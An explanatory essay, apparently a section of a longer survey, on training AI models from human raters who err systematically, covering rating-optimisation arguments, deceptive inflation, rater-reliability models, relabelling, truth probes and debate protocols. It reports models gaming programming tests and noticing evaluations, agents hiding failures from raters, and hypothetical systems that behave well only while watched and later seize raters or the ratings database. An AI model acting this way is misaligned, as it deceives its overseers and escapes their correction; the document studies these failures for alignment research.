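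Today's language models learned from human writing, so their concepts are probably closer to ours than a grid of cells is. That should make direct translation simpler, but it should also make predicting what people would say simpler, so we can't determine from simplicity alone which of the two training produces.

### Representing human judgment and being governed by it

A model can represent what people believe without believing it or aiming to please them. A language model is trained to predict text by people who are mistaken as well as by people who are right, so it will learn common misconceptions. It may represent both that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania and that many people would say Philadelphia. Whether it is a human simulator depends on which of the two determines its answer when someone asks for the capital, so finding the second inside the model isn't enough to show that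 it is one.

A model's answers are also distinct from its aims. A model might answer "Philadelphia" because training rewarded popular answers, without pursuing any goal beyond the conversation. A model that aimed for high ratings would choose its actions for their effect on the ratings, and might interfere with the raters. Most evidence of flattery and copied mistakes concerns answers and doesn't establish anything about aims.

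In Davis's earlier dialogue, *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes*, Doomimir says that the genie "knows, but doesn't care", meaning that an AI system may understand human values well without acting on them. Wentworth makes the same distinction. He expects AI systems to develop a concept of happiness roughly like ours, even without labelled examples, but doubts that training on ratings would make them plan for happiness. Pursuing high ratings earns more reward wherever ratings and happiness differ during training. He thinks Yudkowsky is even more pessimistic, doubting that AI systems would develop the human concept at all.

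Tyre isn't sure that training would produce a model that aims entirely at high ratings. Early in training, a model may know too little about its raters to aim for this. It might first learn simpler motives, such as not hurting people, and keep them after it learns how the ratings work. For this to be safe, a model that sees raters object to stabbing and shooting has to learn to avoid violating people's bodies in general, including in ways nobody thought to rate. But it must not generalise so far that it concludes the real goal is whatever the raters would approve.

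Wentworth answers that general intelligence consists largely of searching for plans using a model of the world, and that fixed habits would matter less in such a system than in people. Tyre replies that GPT-4 is quite general, yet seems to him closer to a pile of overlapping rules of thumb. Neither claims to know what happens inside GPT-4. Wentworth also acknowledges that the outcome depends on how AI develops, since the first systems able to improve themselves might still rely heavily on habits.

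More recent evidence shows that models do sometimes take the grader into account. Since 2025, developers and outside testers have reported reasoning traces (the reasoning a model writes before its answer) in which models write about how their work will be tested or graded. On programming tasks, some models have written that they could pass the tests without solving the problem, and then done so. Others have written that their situation looks like an evaluation.

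These traces bear on whether training gets close to the best predictor of ratings. They are strong evidence that models sometimes represent the scoring process as well as the task, and in some cases this clearly affected what the model did. They are weaker evidence that ratings govern a model's behaviour in general. A model can consider how it will be graded and still try to answer correctly, as an honest student does, and a written trace may not reflect everything that produced an answer. The graders in the programming cases are also mostly programs, so these cases provide little evidence about whether models have learned the misconceptions of human raters.

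### When the difference matters

Tyre originally asked why it would be catastrophic for a model to learn to predict ratings instead of the truth. If the ratings are slightly wrong, we might expect to lose only a little.

Wentworth agrees that small errors are tolerable, provided they are small everywhere. The arithmetic supports him. Let f(x) be the true value of a plan and a(x) its rating, and suppose the two never differ by more than C. If a system picks the plan with the highest rating, its rating is at least as high as that of the truly best plan. The rating overstates the chosen plan's value by at most C and understates the best plan's value by at most C, so

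true value of the chosen plan ≥ true value of the best plan − 2C.

On a ten-point scale with errors of at most half a point, the system loses at most one point, however many plans it searches.

The result is quite different if even one rating has a large error. Suppose the ratings are perfect for 999,999 plans out of a million, all worth between 0 and 10, but the remaining plan is worthless and gets a score of 12. The average error is only 0.000012 points, and a check of 1,000 plans chosen at random would miss the bad one 99.9% of the time. Yet a system that searches all million plans for the highest rating will choose it. Wentworth thinks human ratings are worse than this, because they are predictably and spectacularly wrong in many situations. He notes that a large error may do no harm if the rating and the true value are both very low, since the system won't choose that plan anyway.

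Tyre was not fully persuaded that small inaccuracies are harmless. At 20 he decided to measure his reading by pages per day, and he soon moved to lighter, quicker books. It seemed to him that an imperfect measure had failed on ordinary books. But Wentworth's rule may cover this case. Pages are a fair measure among books of similar difficulty and a very poor one between a textbook and a thriller, and pursuing his goal led Tyre to the books where the measure was worst.

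Tyre also suggested that enough examples might rule out a disastrous error. A trillion varied examples of happiness could define the concept in every respect that people care about, even if its exact boundaries remained vague. An AI system might then prefer people who run as software to people with bodies, which Tyre could accept, but it would not fill the world with figures that act as if they are having fun and feel nothing. Wentworth thinks this might turn out all right if the system aimed at the concept, but he again objects that training on ratings would probably make it aim at the ratings.

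Wentworth's most extreme examples assume a powerful system with that aim. It might arrange the world to look good in a few snapshots, lock the raters into mechanical suits that press the thumbs-up button, or fill the ratings database with approvals. Tyre objects that raters would punish such behaviour in training. Wentworth replies that training would have to simulate the behaviour, and a system that understood its training accurately would know that the real raters were outside the simulation. It would leave the simulated people alone because the real raters were watching. After training, the same aim would lead it to seize the real raters. He adds that this requires no long-term scheme to deceive anyone.

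The reply is coherent, but it requires much more than a model that repeats its raters' misconceptions. The system has to aim at the ratings, understand how its training produces them, and be able to overpower the people involved. A human simulator that only answers questions meets none of these conditions by itself. It causes harm when people rely on it for questions they can't answer, and the harm may be large if they use its answers to choose among plans, as in the diamond vault.

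Readers of the dialogue also disputed whether selecting hard for high ratings always leads to bad plans. One reader cited theorems he had proved with Drake Thomas about ratings that equal the true value plus an independent error. They imply that if extremely good plans are less rare than equally large errors, the plans with extremely high ratings will mostly be good. Another reader replied that the error is unlikely to be independent of a plan's true value, and the first reader agreed that the independence assumption was probably the theorems' biggest weakness. The systematic errors of human raters depend on the answer by definition, so the theorems are hard to apply to them without knowing more about where those errors occur.

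Tyre eventually accepted the argument as a good guess about superintelligent systems, though he expected the future to be strange in ways the argument didn't cover. He and Wentworth agreed that if raters knew everything, training would no longer push a system towards pursuing ratings over truth, because the two would never differ in training. Training would still not determine which of the two the system learned to pursue. Tyre then proposed a weaker condition, that raters need to know only what the AI system knows. Wentworth thought that might be enough to make the ratings safe to train on, though other problems would remain.

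## Ways to learn the truth from raters who err systematically

Ratings alone can't reveal both how often raters are wrong and what the right answers are, so every method of handling systematic error needs something more. Loss correction needs the error rates, adjudication needs experts with time to argue, and the surprisingly popular vote needs raters who can predict one another's answers. Other methods rely on a theory of how raters go wrong, on labels that developers have reason to trust, on what a pretrained model has already learned, or on an opponent who argues against the raters' answers.

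### Reliability scores for raters

The simplest theory is that each rater makes each kind of mistake at a fixed rate. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply Dawid and Skene's method to preference data on this basis. They estimate how often each annotator chooses the first answer, the second or a tie for each possible true preference. Training then gives more weight to comparisons on which reliable annotators agree. The weight depends on

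agreement = 1 − H,

where H is the entropy of the vote, a measure of how evenly it splits. With five equally reliable annotators, agreement is 1 for a 5–0 vote and 0.03 for a 3–2 vote. The paper reports better results than widely used training methods.

Like Dawid and Skene's original method, this one fails when annotators share a misconception, and its weighting then makes the errors worse. Five raters in set B unanimously give the wrong answer on 17% of the hard questions, and this method would give those labels as much weight as any in the dataset.

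*REALM* (2026) estimates one reliability score per annotator while it trains the model. With simulated annotators, it ranked them correctly in all fifteen settings, and the ranking stayed correct when the annotators made systematic errors. The scores were less dependable. On a task with two options, it estimated 0.28 for an annotator whose true score was 0.9. That is a concern for preference data, where raters usually choose between two answers.

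### What the rater is able to judge

A rater may be reliable on some questions and not on others. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* adjusts the Bradley–Terry model for how likely a rater's choice is to match her true preference, given what she knows. In a test with unreliable raters, the adjusted model gave more weight to factual accuracy than existing methods did.

An earlier example shows how such an adjustment could work. Correctness was worth 2.2 points to raters on an easy question and 1.1 on a hard one, while a confident tone was worth 1.5 on both. Suppose the developer knows that raters can follow the hard arguments only half as well. She can fit

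score difference = k × c × (difference in correctness) + t × (difference in tone),

with k at 1 for easy questions and 0.5 for hard ones. The fit gives c = 2.2 and t = 1.5. If she then sets k to 1 everywhere, a correct but hesitant answer beats a wrong but confident one by 0.7 points on hard questions too. This works only if the reward model can recognise a correct answer to a hard question, and only if she has the right k.

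When raters are misled rather than confused, k is negative. A developer who knew that raters get the hard questions in set B wrong 70% of the time could reverse the majority label on those questions. She would be right about 84% of the time with five raters per question, and almost always right with a very large panel. But she can't learn from the ratings alone that raters are usually wrong there. Xu, Ye and colleagues, in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate the chance of a flipped preference separately for each comparison, but any such estimate requires an assumption about which comparisons people get wrong.

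### Raters who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study raters whose judgment is sound but whose view is incomplete, like the people watching the diamond through a camera. From an observation o, the rater forms a belief B(s | o) about what happened, s. She values the observation at the average true value G of the possibilities, weighted by that belief:

value of o = sum over s of B(s | o) × G(s).

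Ordinary RLHF treats this number as the value of what actually happened, so training rewards the policy for what the rater comes to believe.

Suppose an agent installs some software and the rater sees only its log. Success is worth 1 and failure 0. A clean log makes the rater 90% sure of success, so she values it at 0.9. An agent that fails and shows the error messages gets 0, but one that fails and hides them gets 0.9. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the agent raises its score by making the rater overestimate it more. The agent could also fill the log with extra checks, which waste time and reduce the value of a success to 0.95. The rater would then be certain of success and give 0.95, more than the 0.9 she gives a clean log, so training would reinforce the extra checks even though a success without them is worth 1. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification,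 and they prove that under certain conditions RLHF must produce one or both of these failures. Both can occur without the agent intending to deceive anyone.

A developer who knows what the rater believes can sometimes work out the value she places on an event she never knowingly saw. Suppose she gives 1 to an installation she knows worked and 0.9 to a clean log, which leaves her 90% sure that the installation worked. Then 0.9 = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × G(hidden failure), so a hidden failure must be worth 0. But if the developer wrongly thinks a clean log leaves her only 80% sure, the same calculation gives 0.5, and training will treat a hidden failure as half a success.

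The developer also needs enough different observations. Each observation supplies an equation, and the value of each possible course of events is an unknown. If there are more courses of events than observations, several sets of values will fit the ratings unless the developer makes further assumptions about those values.

*Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* proposes a weaker requirement than an exact account of the rater's beliefs, called "belief model covering", and suggests using the internal representations of large pretrained models. One way to use them would be to train the reward model on the rater's ratings with only what she saw as input, then give it the full record. The reward model would then have to apply what it learned from partial views to events that no rater could judge.

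### Goals and mistakes can explain the same behaviour

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann raise the more basic objection in *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018) that we can't tell a person's goals from her mistakes by her behaviour alone. They model behaviour as the result of a set of goals and a planner that turns those goals into actions, mistakes included. Many different combinations of goals and planner produce the same behaviour. Someone who keeps losing at chess may be a bad player who wants to win, a good player who wants to lose, or a person with no goal who follows fixed habits.

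Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. One is that the player is perfectly rational and her only goal is to make exactly the moves she makes. This takes only a few more words than a description of her behaviour. A realistic account has to describe her aims and her weaknesses separately, so it may well be longer.

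The objection applies to the software log, where a hidden failure was worth 0 or 0.5 depending on what the developer assumed about the rater's beliefs. More ratings of the same log wouldn't show which assumption was right. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that someone has to add assumptions that can't be inferred from behaviour, for instance that people who regret a choice had wanted something else.

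Systematic rater error is easier to handle on factual questions than on questions about values, because the developer has already decided that the target is the true answer. If she has an answer key for some questions, she can measure the raters' mistakes on them. She still has to guess how the raters err on questions without a key.

### Training on easy questions

A developer who doesn't know how raters go wrong on hard questions may still know that they are mostly right on easy ones. In set B, she could throw away the labels on the 200 hard questions. The other 800 labels are 95% accurate and their errors are random, so a learner that applied the rule it learned from the easy questions to the hard ones would get all 1,000 right.

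In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) found that language models trained on easy science and general-knowledge questions often did about as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions.

The result is encouraging, but it can't show which rule the models learned. Experts could answer the hard questions in these tests, so a human simulator that predicted what an expert would say would have passed too.

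### Relabelling with a stronger model

A developer can replace doubtful labels instead of discarding them. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) did this in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, for the task of choosing which dictionary sense a word has in a sentence. They had two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's open Gemma 4 31B, relabel all 226,036 human-labelled words in SemCor, the standard training corpus. Each model disagreed with about 21–22% of the original labels, and with about 30% of those for verbs.

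They then retrained three older systems, changing only the labels. Training on GPT-5.5's labels raised the systems' scores on the standard test, which kept its original human labels, from 77.7% to 81.1%, from 79.6% to 82.4% and from 81.6% to 84.1%. On a version of the test that other researchers had corrected, the scores rose by between 5.3 and 6.2 points.

The human errors seem to have been systematic. SemCor's annotators gave words their first-listed sense 73.7% of the time, compared with 68.1% for GPT-5.5. After retraining, the systems did 11.7 to 17.6 points better on test words whose correct sense was not the first one, and 0.5 to 3.3 points worse on the rest. Apparently the annotators had chosen the first sense too often, and the older systems had learned from them to do the same.

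The new labels contain the relabelling model's errors instead. Philippov and colleagues argue that a system that had merely absorbed GPT-5.5's quirks would have scored worse against human labels, but the actual system scored better. This is good evidence about quirks that people don't share, but little evidence about mistakes that people and models have in common, because those would count as correct on the test.

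They also point out that the two models, from different companies, disagreed with SemCor at very similar rates for each part of speech, and they take this as a sign that the corpus is at fault. But the two models could also produce this pattern by making similar mistakes, and Kohli found that AI judges from different companies often make the same mistakes. Philippov and colleagues acknowledge, when discussing their own corrections to the test labels, that they can't rule out biases shared across model families. Some of the disagreements may not be errors at all. When three professional lexicographers reviewed 363 difficult test items, all three chose the same sense for only 35.5% of them.

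Relabelling also needs a rater that is better than the original ones. Such a rater was available in this case, and the whole job cost $866 with GPT-5.5 and $155 with Gemma. No such rater exists for questions that neither people nor existing models can answer reliably.

### Methods that use no labels

If a pretrained model already represents the right answer, labels may be unnecessary. Unsupervised elicitation looks for that answer inside the model or in the pattern of its judgments, on the assumption that truth has a structure that errors lack.

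Contrast-consistent search, which Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. For each question, the developer feeds the model the question followed by "Yes" and then the question followed by "No", and records the internal activations for both. She subtracts the average activation of each group, so that the method can't simply detect which word came last. She then fits a linear probe that turns the two sets of activations into probabilities, p⁺ and p⁻, that each version is true. The probe minimises

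loss = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term penalises contradictions, and the second penalises uncertainty. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and 0.9 and 0.9 give 1.45.

This calculation uses no human labels, so human error can't affect it directly. But when "Yes" becomes "No", whether most people would agree with the answer reverses, just as its truth does. A probe that tracks popular belief can therefore reach the same low loss as one that tracks truth, and so can a probe that classifies every true answer as false and every false answer as true.

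Internal coherence maximization, which Wen and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses the model's predictions instead of its activations. It searches for a set of true/false labels that scores well on how accurately the model can predict each label after seeing all the others as examples, and on how few contradictions the labels contain. Labelling every claim "true" would make the labels very predictable, but they would contradict one another wherever the data include incompatible claims. Canavan and colleagues report that fine-tuning on labels found this way has matched fine-tuning on correct labels for small training sets. Here too, the best-scoring labels may follow a concept other than truth that the model easily recognises.

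Canavan and colleagues tested how much this matters in two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They compared contrast-consistent search with other probes and several ways of prompting. They also repeatedly put the model's own earlier answers into the prompt as examples, as a substitute for internal coherence maximization that needs less computation. Previous work had found that the two methods give labels of similar accuracy. To test easy-to-hard training, they used a probe trained on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger.

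Their first set of tests added features that might be more salient to the model than truth. Each item contained a correct and an incorrect solution to a school mathematics problem, and the researchers altered one of the two at random. Extra punctuation changed most methods' accuracy by less than 5 percentage points, and a change of tense by less than 2. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions, most methods lost more than 10 points. That feature is the most like a rater's opinion, so the result suggests that these methods may find human belief instead of truth.

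Changing the question didn't always help. When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly every method sorted them by political leaning. When the prompt asked about sexual explicitness in online comments, most methods tracked toxicity at least as closely as explicitness.

The second problem was unbalanced data. When developers look for rare sabotage, nearly all their examples will be harmless. Canavan and colleagues tested this on sequences of computer commands, using a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means ranking every safe sequence above every malicious one. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no method that learned from them scored above 0.75. Easy-to-hard training, which didn't use those examples, reached 0.87 with the larger model but only 0.67 with the smaller one. On mathematics, however, the probes did worse when every training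 solution was correct, but as well as usual or better when every one was wrong.

The third test mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no true answer. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and unsure about the opinions. The researchers measured what share of the spread in the scores came from the mathematics. A share of 50% would mean equal confidence on both. Every method stayed below 60%, including some that judged the mathematics well.

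Combining many probes, or combining unsupervised and easy-to-hard training, helped on some tests but solved none of the problems reliably. The results may overstate how well the unsupervised probes work, because the researchers used correct answers to decide which end of each probe meant "true". But they didn't test methods that fine-tune the model, such as weak-to-strong training with the confidence loss, and the mixture of mathematics and politics was rather artificial.

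The hardest problem may be noticing such a failure once the method is in use. These methods are most valuable where there is no answer key to check against, and a probe that had found popular opinion instead of the truth would still give confident, consistent answers.

### Debate with an opponent who can overturn answers

Another approach is to change how people judge. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person decides who won. In 2025, Geoffrey Irving of the UK government's AI Security Institute proposed a rule meant to make debate tolerate systematic human errors. In his version, Alice argues that a claim is true and Bob argues that it is false. The argument branches into smaller and smaller questions until it reaches ones a person answers directly.

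The rule assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ, although nobody knows which ones. Bob may choose any set of questions that makes up at most ε of μ, and whenever the debate reaches one of them, he can replace the person's answer with any other. If both sides play perfectly, Alice wins only if her argument survives the most damaging set Bob could choose. The real human errors also make up at most ε of μ, so her argument should survive them too.

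Suppose ε is 1% and each question makes up 0.01% of the distribution. Bob can overturn 100 answers, so a claim that depends on one question loses even if it is true and the person answered correctly. A claim with 300 lines of support, each sufficient by itself and each resting on a different question, still has at least 200 of them.

Bob's set is too large to write down, so Irving suggests using a copy of Bob from the start of the debate, called Cliff. Whenever a question reaches the human, Cliff decides whether to overturn the answer and is then reset to that starting state. Testing Cliff on random questions from μ shows whether he overturns too many answers. Irving admits that Cliff would need to have worked out a lot in advance, and that the result for perfect players may not fully hold for players with limited computing power.

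The choice of μ matters a great deal. It could describe the questions people normally face or the ones that trained debaters put to them, and these may be very different. Suppose people normally face a million questions and answer 99% of them correctly, but the debaters steer towards 5,000 strange ones among them. People could be wrong on all 5,000 and still be within the 1% error limit. Developers can observe the second distribution by running the debaters, but they still have to assume that people are mostly right on it.

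Wei Dai, commenting on the proposal, asked how anyone could find the right value of ε when many important questions have no source of true answers to compare with the human ones. Irving replied that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes give better answers, and that comparing these with ordinary answers gives some information about ε if we know μ. Alternatively, he suggested, developers could raise ε until debate stops being useful for the work they want done, then lower it slightly, though he conceded that this option "isn't amazing".

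These replies leave most of the objection unanswered. The first is reasonable, but it misses any mistake that the better team also makes. The second gives the largest error rate at which debate is still useful, but people's actual error rate may be higher or lower.

The opposite worry, that the rule may be too strict, also came up in the discussion. Only a tiny share of possible questions will bear on any particular claim. If Bob learns the claim before choosing which human answers to overturn, he may be able to overturn every one that could have supported it.

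### Judges who already know the AI's answer

Irving's rule treats human errors as a fixed feature of the questions. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied an error that depends on what the judge has already heard. They began with transcripts from a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with an unreliable chatbot answered difficult questions better than either the people or the chatbot could alone. That result had suggested that people could supervise a model on subjects they didn't know well.

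On factual questions, people sent the chatbot an average of 4.5 messages before giving a right answer and 5.6 before giving a wrong one. They were most often right when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants answered on their own when they knew the answer and otherwise copied the model.

This strategy can look like good supervision. Suppose a person knows 30% of the answers and copies the model on the rest, and the model is right 70% of the time on every kind of question. Together they score 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.70 = 79%, which is better than either alone, although the person judged only questions she could have answered herself. As models improve and questions get harder, she will know fewer answers and copy more. The transcripts don't prove that people used this strategy, since harder questions may simply lead to longer conversations. The pattern also didn't appear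 on a reading task, where people had too little time to read the story and find the answer themselves.

In a new experiment, 192 people answered questions hard enough that few of them would know the answers. An early version of GPT-3.5 scored 75% alone. People who could talk to it scored 69%, and people who also saw its arguments for both possible answers scored 73%, so neither group did better than someone who always copied the model.

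The main experiment gave people more time. In it, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. They saw an answer to each question from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and knew it was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". They then spent about 20 minutes per question checking the answer online. Half of them also got six research suggestions from the same model. The freelancers scored 73% with the suggestions and 74% without, a difference that could easily be chance.

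Checking made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. Finding no contradiction is evidence that an answer is right, but a careful checker should still become less confident in wrong answers on average. For example, if she starts 75% sure of each answer and finds a contradiction for 40% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones, her confidence should rise to 83% when she finds none and fall to 27% when she finds one. Her average confidence in the wrong answers should therefore fall to about 60%.

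Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. Participants may also have trusted GPT-4 too little at first and then adjusted toward its real accuracy. The participants' research was of some use, because their confidence rose more when the model was right. The suggestions were poor, however. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to help a non-expert find the right answer.

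The experiments tested only simple procedures, with models from 2023 and non-expert judges, so they don't show that a full debate would fail. Earlier experiments did find that debate had an advantage over advice from a single AI system, but the adviser in those experiments argued for the wrong answer half the time, so trusting it was a bad strategy. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using such a procedure did better than judges who only heard a leading model argue for its own answer.

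Confirmation bias also makes Irving's ε harder to estimate. Judges may make more mistakes on a question when they know, or can guess, which answer a capable model favours. An error rate measured on judges who have no such hint could be too low for judges who do.
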